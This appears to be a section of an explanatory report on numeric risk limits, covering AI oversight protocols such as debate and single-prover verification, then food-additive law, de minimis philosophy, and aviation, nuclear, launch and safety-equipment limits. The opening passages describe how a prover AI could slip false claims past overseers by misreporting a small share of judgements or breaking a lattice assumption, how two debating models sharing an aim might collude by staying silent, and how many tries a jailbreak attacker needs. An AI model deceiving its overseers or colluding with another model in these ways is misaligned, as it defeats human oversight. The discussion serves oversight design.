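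All these protocols need two debaters who really compete. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that people can count on two AI systems having equal abilities and one of them being truthful, so they go back to a single prover. Their main protocols work when a conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. To get a false conclusion accepted, the prover has to misreport more than that fraction, and random checks will probably find a false report. If the fraction is 1%, about 2,760 checks bring the chance of missing every false report below 2⁻⁴⁰, however many judgements there are. Other steps stop the prover from changing its answers after it sees which ones the verifier will check.

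This condition looks doubtful for a long legal contract, an example Chen and colleagues give. The 2023 debate paper also uses contracts as an example, and mentions that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A contract with one fatal clause among 10,000 is only 0.01% wrong. Asking several people about each clause doesn't help much, because the prover still has to misreport only a tiny share of the answers. A harmful line hidden in a long program poses the same difficulty.

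One of their other protocols relies on a hardness assumption, that a lattice problem called SIS takes too long to solve. Cryptographers have tested this assumption for decades, but here it must hold even when the prover is a very capable AI. AI models have recently found new attacks on lattice problems. A model that could solve SIS might be able to get false claims past its overseers.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that most of this work assumes an AI's advantage over people is mainly computational. It argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems, so a theory of oversight should be built around learning.

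A theorem about an honest debater's chances of winning also doesn't show that training will produce honest debaters. In the 2023 scheme, people judge debates only during training. Afterwards, users trust the first model's answer unless the second model objects. The second might not object if the two models shared an aim that outweighed winning.

### What carries over without a proof

Developers can still state which attacker they have in mind and how much effort that attacker may spend. Tests of AI models often report the percentage of attack prompts that succeed, but an attacker needs only one success. Villa and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how many prompts an attack needs. For example, if a model resists 99.9% of attack prompts and each try is independent, an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average and has a 99% chance of succeeding within about 4,600.

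A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit an attacker's attempts by counting suspicious prompts and closing the account, much as QUIC closes a connection after too many forged packets. An attacker who has downloaded the model can keep trying in private. A model therefore needs a separate risk figure for each way of releasing it.

Developers can also add up the risk over all uses, as NIST does when it limits the chance of a repeated IV over the whole life of a key. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate risks, even if the failures aren't independent. Keeping the average risk of a given catastrophe below one in a trillion per use therefore keeps its total chance below 1% over ten billion uses. If many uses would fail together, the true chance may be much lower than the sum, but a developer needs evidence before relying on that. The limit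 on tries also has to cover all of an attacker's accounts together, because one person can open a thousand.

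## How the law moved from zero risk to negligible risk

In 1958 the US Congress came close to writing the certainty standard into law. As it tightened the rules on food additives, Congressman James Delaney secured a clause banning any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Delaney Clause made no exception for tiny risks. Congress passed matching clauses for colourings in 1960 and later for animal drugs.

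Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary then in charge of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave Congress a sensible argument for this. He said scientists could judge whether a substance caused cancer, but nobody knew how to set a safe dose of one that did. People already took in some carcinogens they couldn't avoid, and Flemming saw no reason to add more on purpose.

Toxicologists later developed rough ways to estimate the risk from a small dose. Cooper, who was the FDA's chief counsel in the late 1970s, describes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* how the agency grew steadily more confident in these estimates. The FDA eventually used them to get around the clause.

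### A risk of 1 in 19 billion

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, while accepting that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. If all 240 million Americans had faced these maximum risks, the orange dye would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing a single extra cancer, and the red dye would have caused about 27 extra cancers.

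The FDA relied on an old legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, meaning "the law doesn't concern itself with trifles." A de minimis risk is one so small that law or policy treats it as no risk, and the agency proposed to treat any lifetime cancer risk below one in a million as de minimis. The campaign group Public Citizen sued the agency and won.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that the estimates were right and agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that a person would run a one-in-a-million risk by spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington. But it concluded "with some reluctance" that the clause for colourings had no de minimis exception. Congress had told the FDA to weigh several factors for other hazards, including how much of a dye people would be exposed to, but had said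 only that a dye found to cause cancer "shall not be listed". A House committee had also considered and rejected letting scientists approve minute amounts.

The judges saw that the rule could make people less safe. A company that couldn't use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other poisoning, because only cancer had a limit of zero. They still found Congress's choice understandable, because colourings do little except look nice, so little would be lost by banning them, and Congress could change the law if the ban had bad results. They left open whether the clause for food additives was equally strict. The industry had warned that reading that clause strictly would threaten vitamins C and D, calcium and protein, all of which had caused cancer in at least one animal test.

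Society could tolerate a zero-risk limit for lipstick. Whether it could tolerate one for advanced AI depends on how much people would lose by doing without the technology, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government had also lost, but the U.S. Department of Justice opposed the request in its brief in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, and the Court declined to hear the case.

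The clause for colourings is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, "as a matter of law". Two studies had found cancer in male rats given large doses, through a hormonal mechanism that doesn't occur in humans. In the same announcement, the agency said the available science didn't support claims that the dye puts people at risk. DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025) explains that the clause applies even where the probability of harm to people is low or nil. Food companies have until January 2027 to change their recipes and drug companies until January 2028, which suggests that the agency didn't consider the dye an urgent danger.

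### Benzene and significant risk

The Supreme Court had dealt with another strict-sounding law in 1980. Congress had told the Labor Department to set limits on toxic substances at work so that, as far as feasible, "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". Benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high doses. The department's safety agency, OSHA, assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, which it considered the lowest feasible level.

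The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on the reasons. In the leading opinion, four justices held that "safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", noting that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. They said that before OSHA could tighten a limit, it had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the old one.

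The opinion used two examples to illustrate significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene is. The justices left the agency to judge risks between these two, which differ by a factor of a million.

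But these odds cover different amounts of exposure, a single drink and a regular habit. Somebody who has eight such drinks a day for 70 years has about 204,000 of them, for a total risk of roughly 1 in 5,000, which is only five times smaller than the risk that might well be significant.

OSHA had a usable estimate from an industry witness, who said current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The agency thought the estimate was too low to rely on and offered none of its own. In 1987, after the demand for a number had delayed the limit by several years, it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with a risk assessment to support it.

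The benzene decision made uncertainty count against the regulator, whereas the Delaney Clause had made uncertainty about the dose count against the product. The justices still let OSHA use cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. They also pointed out that if a limit turned out to be too loose, medical tests on workers would reveal it and OSHA could tighten it. A regulator of advanced AI held to the same standard would need to show a significant risk of an event that has never happened, and couldn't count on being able to correct the limit afterwards.

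### How zero became one in a million

Congress dropped the zero-risk standard for pesticides in 1996. Until then, a pesticide residue could be legal on raw tomatoes but illegal in ketchup, because a residue that became more concentrated in processing counted as a food additive and came under the Delaney Clause. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tried to exempt trivial risks, but another appeals court stopped it in 1992.

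The Food Quality Protection Act took pesticide residues out of the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them. A House committee explained that for a carcinogen with no known safe dose, this meant a lifetime risk of at most about one in a million, so the standard permits some risk despite its strict wording. The EPA must also add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and use around the home, and consider together pesticides that do harm in the same way.

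The figure of one in a million has a rather casual history. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute asked what an animal test could show about safety. If none of 100 animals develops a tumour, the 99% upper confidence limit on the risk at that dose is still 4.5%. They proposed starting from this limit and calculating how far to cut the dose to reach what they called "virtual safety". They used a risk of 1 in 100 million as an example and said that other figures would do.

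They assumed that individuals differ in the dose that gives them cancer, and that these doses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They deliberately made the curve wide, so that cutting the dose tenfold moves it only one standard deviation down the curve. A 4.5% risk lies 1.70 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a 1 in 100 million risk lies 5.61 below it. The difference is about 3.92, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^3.92, or about 8,300. For a risk of one in a million, the factor is about 1,100.

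The FDA needed such a figure for meat. In 1962 Congress had allowed farmers to give animals carcinogenic drugs if an approved test found no residue in the food. But tests kept getting more sensitive, so "no residue" became a stricter standard every few years for reasons unrelated to health. In 1973 the FDA proposed defining "no residue" as a residue with a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 100 million. In 1977 it settled on 1 in 1 million, mainly because the stricter figure would restrict drugs for little gain in health. Food could then contain a small residue and still meet the "no residue" standard. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, therefore refers to residues "at or above the 'no residue' level".

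With Mantel and Bryan's curve, accepting a hundred times the risk allowed only about seven times the dose. If risk is proportional to dose, as the FDA assumed in a later proposal, accepting a hundred times the risk allows a hundred times the dose. So the amount of a chemical that "one in a million" permits can depend heavily on the curve used for doses too small to test.

The EPA now generally works with a range of risks. When it cleans up contaminated land, it aims for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. It starts from the stricter end and relaxes the target where there are practical reasons. For some air pollutants, it treats about 1 in 10,000 as the most that the worst-exposed person should normally bear, and tries to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. If all 340 million Americans bore the higher risk, about 490 a year would get cancer as a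 result, compared with about five at the lower risk. The higher risk is easier to defend when only a few households beside a factory bear it.

### Ignoring risks one at a time

Philosophers have asked whether people should ignore a risk just because it is small. Small risks add up, so someone who ignores each of a million independent one-in-a-million risks ignores a 63% chance of at least one harm.

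Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this into a dilemma. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and officials in each of 100,000 villages of 100 people consider it. Each village has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death, which its officials might reasonably call negligible. Across all ten million people, about ten deaths are expected and at least one is almost certain. If each village applies the principle separately, they all ignore the risk despite that near-certainty. So the decision should cover the whole population over time, including all the other chemicals people will be exposed to. Nobody can predict all that, and the main attraction of ignoring small risks was avoiding such work.

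The second half of the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a regulator can set a total risk and divide it without predicting everything. If people may bear a combined risk of 1 in 1,000 from no more than 1,000 chemicals, the regulator can allow each chemical a risk of one in a million. But one in a million is then a share of a limited total rather than a risk too small to think about, so someone has to keep count of the chemicals.

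Lundgren and Stefánsson's other objection applies even to a single decision. Suppose a committee is choosing between two paints for a playground. They cost the same and work equally well, but one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores that risk, it must judge the paints equally good, which is plainly wrong because the safer paint is never worse than the other and sometimes better.

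Choosing the threshold is also hard. One proposal is to ignore any man-made risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but natural risks such as radon gas can be serious. Another is to ignore harm that nobody could detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's reply that the same number of extra deaths can be detectable in one population and not in another. Five extra deaths per 1,000 people from a disease are obvious where almost nobody used to die of it, but invisible where 100 per 1,000 already did.

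The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks the threshold for negligible risk is vague, like the line between short and tall. He says nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that this depends on how many people bear the risk, since in an imaginary world of 10²⁰ people it would kill about 100 million.

In 1939, the French mathematician Émile Borel had already made the threshold for a negligible probability depend on scale. According to *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of probability theory, he called a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. The terrestrial threshold is a billion times lower than the human one, and a billion was about half the world's population at the time.

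| Proposed threshold | Source | Expected number harmed if each of 8 billion people bears it once |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Buffon, 1777 | 800,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Borel's human scale; FDA, 1977 | 8,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | Mantel and Bryan's example, 1961 | 80 |
| 10⁻¹² | Peterson, 2002 | 0.008 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | Borel's terrestrial scale | 0.000008 |

Borel belonged to a tradition that used such thresholds to connect probability with experience. On this view, an event singled out in advance won't happen if its probability is very small. This rule concerns what to expect and doesn't settle whether a precaution is worth taking. The event must be singled out in advance because every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, far below even the cosmic threshold, yet one of them turns up every time.

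### In defence of negligible probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the gambling puzzle that led the naturalist Buffon to argue for ignoring small probabilities. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds a dollar to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. But the player wins $4 or less three times out of four, and nobody would pay a fortune to play. Buffon proposed disregarding any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, since a healthy man of 56 disregards his 1 in 10,189 chance of dying within a day. Over a year, however, that daily risk adds up to about 1 in 28, which a man of 56 would be unwise to disregard when deciding whether to make a will.

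Two philosophers named Smith have defended more careful versions. Nicholas Smith argues that no decision can require infinite precision, so every decision has some probability small enough to ignore. The threshold varies between decisions, which is meant to stop anyone from dismissing half a million one-in-a-million risks one by one. According to the encyclopedia, he permits people to ignore such outcomes but does not require it. Someone who counts them and pays a fortune to play the coin game therefore does not violate his principle.

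Martin Smith treats a possible outcome as negligible if it would be abnormal enough, meaning that it would need a special explanation, rather than if it is improbable enough. A fatal crash on a short, familiar drive would need such an explanation, such as failed brakes. Holding the fatal ticket in a lottery that kills one ticket-holder would not, however many tickets there are. So he would let a driver ignore the risk of a crash but wouldn't let a ticket-holder ignore the risk of death in a lottery with a billion tickets, even if the crash is more probable.

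This test also works better when somebody has split a risk into parts. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 15,000 and a wall has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown. Each risk is below the threshold, but the 1 in 10,000 chance of asbestos of either kind is above it. Abnormality doesn't add up like this, because finding one kind or the other is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two.

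Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) that the playground problem remains, since the children's rare condition could be arbitrarily abnormal. Martin Smith suggests a tie-break in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The committee first compares the paints without the negligible risk and, if they come out equal, takes that risk into account and chooses the safer paint. This works only for exact ties, so the committee would still be allowed to buy the riskier paint if it were a penny cheaper.

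Risk analysts Aven and Seif defend the de minimis principle as a useful way of handling risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues instead that evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, so rounding down to zero is sometimes reasonable. But coarse evidence is a poor reason for reassurance, because an analyst who can't tell one in a billion from one in a thousand would be rash to round down to zero.

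The two sides disagree most sharply about extreme outcomes. Lundgren and Stefánsson think people clearly shouldn't ignore the worst risks, and they object that the most dangerous levels of radon in a building are also the most abnormal. Martin Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high reading isn't hard to explain just because we know radon levels are usually low, but it would be if the building materials had already passed a thorough test. He accepts that some terrible possibilities are negligible. For example, someone driving to the shops could in theory injure a diplomat on the way to crucial talks and so lead to nuclear war, but Smith thinks the driver can ignore this when choosing a route.

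Even by his test, a catastrophe from advanced AI would be much harder to dismiss than the shopper's nuclear war. People know what a normal drive to the shops is like, but they have no such experience of machines more capable than themselves. If such a machine did something disastrous, many AI developers would not find it hard to explain.

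## Numeric risk limits for aircraft, reactors and other engineered systems

An airliner or a reactor can kill people, so the regulator sets a limit on how often that may happen, and the builder has to show that the design stays within it. Regulators of such machines rarely ask whether a risk is small enough to ignore.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to satisfy the agency's safety rule for aircraft systems. American designers of large airliners use it to list the ways systems could fail, called failure conditions, and classify each by how bad its effects would be. Worse classes have lower permitted probabilities.

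| Class | Typical effect | Most that the guidance allows, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The word "about" gives some leeway. Component failure rates are never very precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated probability of three in a billion for a catastrophic condition.

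The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible catastrophe to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

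10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

One in a billion is therefore a share of a total, and the total was based on the accident rate at the time rather than on a theory of how many deaths are acceptable. If an aircraft had 200 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would all pass, but the total risk would be twice what the British intended.

The FAA also defines the limit in words. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects it to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. One condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever happening, which fits the description. But 100 conditions at the limit would cause about nine accidents. The FAA says the numbers are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. It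 has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test an aircraft for that long. Manufacturers instead calculate the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of components. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

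In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can go unnoticed for many flights. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, and the other part fails once in a million hours, the probability of both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. This calculation assumes the failures are independent. If 1% of the events that break one part also break the other, the probability rises to about 11 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

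The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be, and any group of failures counts as a single one unless the manufacturer shows they are independent. Failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen are exempt, but a manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for the exemption. The manufacturer also may not lower the calculated probability by assuming good weather. The calculation normally assigns a probability of 1 to conditions the aircraft is built to handle, such as landing in fog.

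The FAA doesn't require a probability for some hazards. Nobody can test complex software in every possible state, so the FAA accepts "development assurance" instead, which means writing and checking the software by methods that get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. The FAA also requires particular design features for some evacuation equipment, rather than applying the probability rule, because too many different things can lead to an evacuation.

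Crew error is another exception, because the FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate its probability. If the crew can be expected to recognise a warning and the response isn't too much work, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. In its safety analysis, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it.

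This classification raised the permitted probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, a factor of 10,000. It also meant the ban on single failures no longer applied, and Boeing let the software act on the reading of one sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly activated the software while the crews were dealing with several other warnings. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

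The mistake was an earlier assumption about people, which determined which limit applied. The crashes could have happened even if the sensor was as reliable as Boeing calculated. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The redesigned software compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree.

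Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out part of it. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognise a warning and have time to act, using a simulator in complicated cases. If a crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer has to consider changing the system. But the FAA doesn't assign a probability to crew error, so manufacturers still treat a response as certain in their analysis once it has passed these checks.

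### The American goals for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its 1986 safety goals relative to the risks that people already face. The goals, as described in an NRC policy paper, are that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of being killed promptly in an accident, and that the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people in the wider area. The commission chose 0.1% after asking for comments, though many in the industry thought 1% was more appropriate.

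In the 1980s, an American had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals amount to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Goals defined this way change with the background risk. Accidental deaths per head have risen in the United States since then, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC counted overdoses and updated its figures, reactors could be slightly more dangerous and still meet the prompt-death goal.

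A neighbour's risk of death is hard to calculate directly because it depends on the wind, the population and how quickly people leave. The NRC therefore also uses limits on what happens inside the plant. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large release of radioactive material before people have had time to leave should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

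These figures are consistent with the goals. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years and kills an average neighbour less than one time in 20, that neighbour's risk stays under 1 in 2 million a year. Core damage once in 10,000 years meets the cancer goal if it gives people in the area less than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer. Both chances are lower than that in the NRC's studies. In its 1986 statement, the NRC also suggested a limit of one in a million a year for any large release, but it never settled on a definition of "large" and gave up trying in 1993.

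A plant's engineers estimate these frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through every safeguard that might fail. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and the power stays off long enough to damage the core one time in ten. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or five in a million a year. The engineers then add up the frequencies of all the sequences they have thought of.

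The core damage limit applies to each reactor. The United States has slightly fewer than 100 reactors. If 100 reactors were all exactly at the limit, the chance of core damage in at least one would be about 1% a year and 33% over 40 years. Core damage doesn't always lead to a large release of radioactive material. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

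The NRC's goals are policy, not regulation, so an operator doesn't break the law just by missing them. The agency has used them mainly to judge whether a new requirement for existing plants is worth imposing. They partly define "safe enough", because the case for an expensive improvement is weak if plants are already well within them.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

British law gives a company less reason to stop reducing risk once it has met a limit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the safety regulator HSE, divides risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is unacceptable. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups, and anything in between is tolerable if certain conditions hold.

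HSE took the limit for workers from its earlier work on nuclear power, where it judged a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year to be just tolerable for a large group over much of a working life. It set the limit for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". For the lower boundary, it looked at the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an extra one in a million raises it by 0.01%.

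In the top band, the activity has to stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. In the middle band, people accept the risk in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, but they expect somebody to assess it properly, review it from time to time and keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A tolerable risk is therefore very different from a negligible one. If a factory has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing its neighbour, that may be tolerable, but only while the factory makes something useful and an inspector checks that the owner is still looking for ways to reduce the risk.

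Even in the bottom band, companies must take any precaution that is reasonably practicable, though HSE doesn't usually press them to do more. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public a year. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the tenants at risk were often young and had little say in the matter.

HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". Construction workers, for example, had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. The duty to reduce risks usually matters more than the limits, and it starts with established good practice, whatever the calculated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even if somebody uses the machine for only a minute.

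The limits also depend on how much it costs to avoid the risk. Turning down a plan for new houses near a chemical plant costs less than rebuilding a plant that already has neighbours, so HSE generally advises against the houses if the residents' yearly risk would exceed 1 in 100,000. That is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public.

### A worked example of gross disproportion

Under the "reasonably practicable" standard, a company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British courts have held this since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed.

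Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent 1,000 × 1/40,000 × 20 = 0.5 deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the value the British government uses in its decisions, the benefit is £1 million.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a valve that cost £3 million. Under ALARP the company would probably have to buy it, because a cost of three times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate when the risk is this close to the limit. No law sets the multiple that counts as grossly disproportionate, but HSE suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s that it might be about two where the risk to the public is low and ten where it is high. On that basis the company would have to spend up to about £10 million.

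If the neighbours' initial risk were 1 in 2 million, halving it would prevent only 0.005 deaths, a benefit worth £10,000. Even ten times that sum wouldn't pay for the valve. So the duty weakens as the risk falls, but it never suddenly ends.

ALARP alone would let a company impose a risk of any size if reducing it was expensive enough, so HSE needs the upper limit as well. HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, "however small the likelihood".

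### Two governments rethink the duty

Similarly, American nuclear rules require operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) as well as below fixed limits. The ALARA requirement rests on the linear no-threshold model (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). In this model, every dose adds a cancer risk proportional to its size, so lowering any dose lowers the risk. At low doses, though, it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a given cancer.

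In May 2025 President Trump ordered a complete revision of the commission's regulations. The final versions were due within 18 months, by 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The commission did not publish its proposal on radiation until July 2026, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, lists the final rule for 17 February 2027.

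The proposal would abolish ALARA but keep the dose limits. Operators would instead follow a "graded approach", with stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limit (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change only removes ambiguity and doesn't lower the standard. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

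How much this matters depends on how far below the limit doses are now and whether they stay there. American workers may receive up to 50 millisieverts a year. Under the linear model, with the usual estimate of about a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, each year at that dose adds about a 1 in 400 chance of dying of cancer later. That is more than double the highest risk that HSE considers tolerable for workers. At the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the added risk is about 1 in 20,000. Most workers receive far less than the limit, and the commission expects the remaining rules and industry practice to keep it that way. It also says that the limits are well below the doses associated with health effects, which is hard to reconcile with the linear model. But a limit that was acceptable alongside a duty to stay well below it isn't necessarily acceptable as a target.

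The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC has also approved changes to inspections of large existing reactors that cut safety inspection resources by about 38%. For new reactors, the American Action Forum, a think tank, describes a licensing rule that lets developers propose risk measures suited to their own designs. This makes sense because "core damage" means little in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid, but it will also make it harder to compare one reactor's figures with another's. In July 2026 the NRC proposed further licensing changes, which Nieh said would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

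Britain is reconsidering the gross disproportion test. The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended that companies should have to do only what is proportionate to the risk. Under that rule, the £3 million valve in the example above would probably no longer be compulsory. Burges Salmon, another law firm, traces the idea to a judge in an earlier case who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. The firm also reports that the government accepted the review's recommendations in principle in November 2025 and promised to carry them out within two years.

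The three bands look less likely to change. In June 2025, before the review came out, HSE said it did not intend to change the principles behind them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British reactors, treats the tolerability of risk as central to its own framework.

### Rocket launches and safety equipment

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, and its regulation 14 CFR 450.101 limits the risk to the public. For each launch, the expected number of casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public must be no more than 1 in 10,000, and no member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty. Until 2016, debris, explosions and toxic gas each had a separate limit of 30 expected casualties in a million. The FAA merged these into one limit and rounded the total up from 90 in a million to 100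 in a million, or 1 in 10,000.

To show compliance, the company simulates failures at each stage of the flight, works out where the debris would land and counts the people there. The regulation also requires the company to protect against unlikely failures that would have severe consequences, for example by having a way to end the flight before the rocket reaches a town.

Florida now has about 100 launches a year. Someone who faced the maximum risk from each one would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of death or serious injury each year.

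IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, covers systems such as the one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the last. Equipment that has to act no more than once a year may fail up to one time in ten at SIL 1 and up to one time in 10,000 at SIL 4. For equipment that works continuously, the limits are 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. The two scales roughly match if you round a year to 10,000 hours.

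The company or its regulator, not the standard, decides how much risk is tolerable and then works out how reliable the equipment has to be. For example, if a tank would burst once in ten years without protection and the company will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most one time in 2,000 when it is needed, which requires SIL 3. The manufacturer calculates the hardware's failure rate from data on its components. As in aviation, software gets no failure rate, and the standard instead prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels.

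### The limits side by side

The table converts each limit to a yearly figure. It assumes an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, a launch site with 100 launches a year and safety equipment that runs all the time.

| Limit | As the regulator states it | What it applies to | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One airliner | 1 in 330,000 |
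| All 100 assumed conditions together | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | One airliner | 1 in 3,300 |
| Core damage, US | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | One reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release, US | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | One reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, US | 0.1% of other accident risks | Average neighbour | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer death from a reactor, US | 0.1% of other cancer risks | Average person in the area | 1 in 500,000 |
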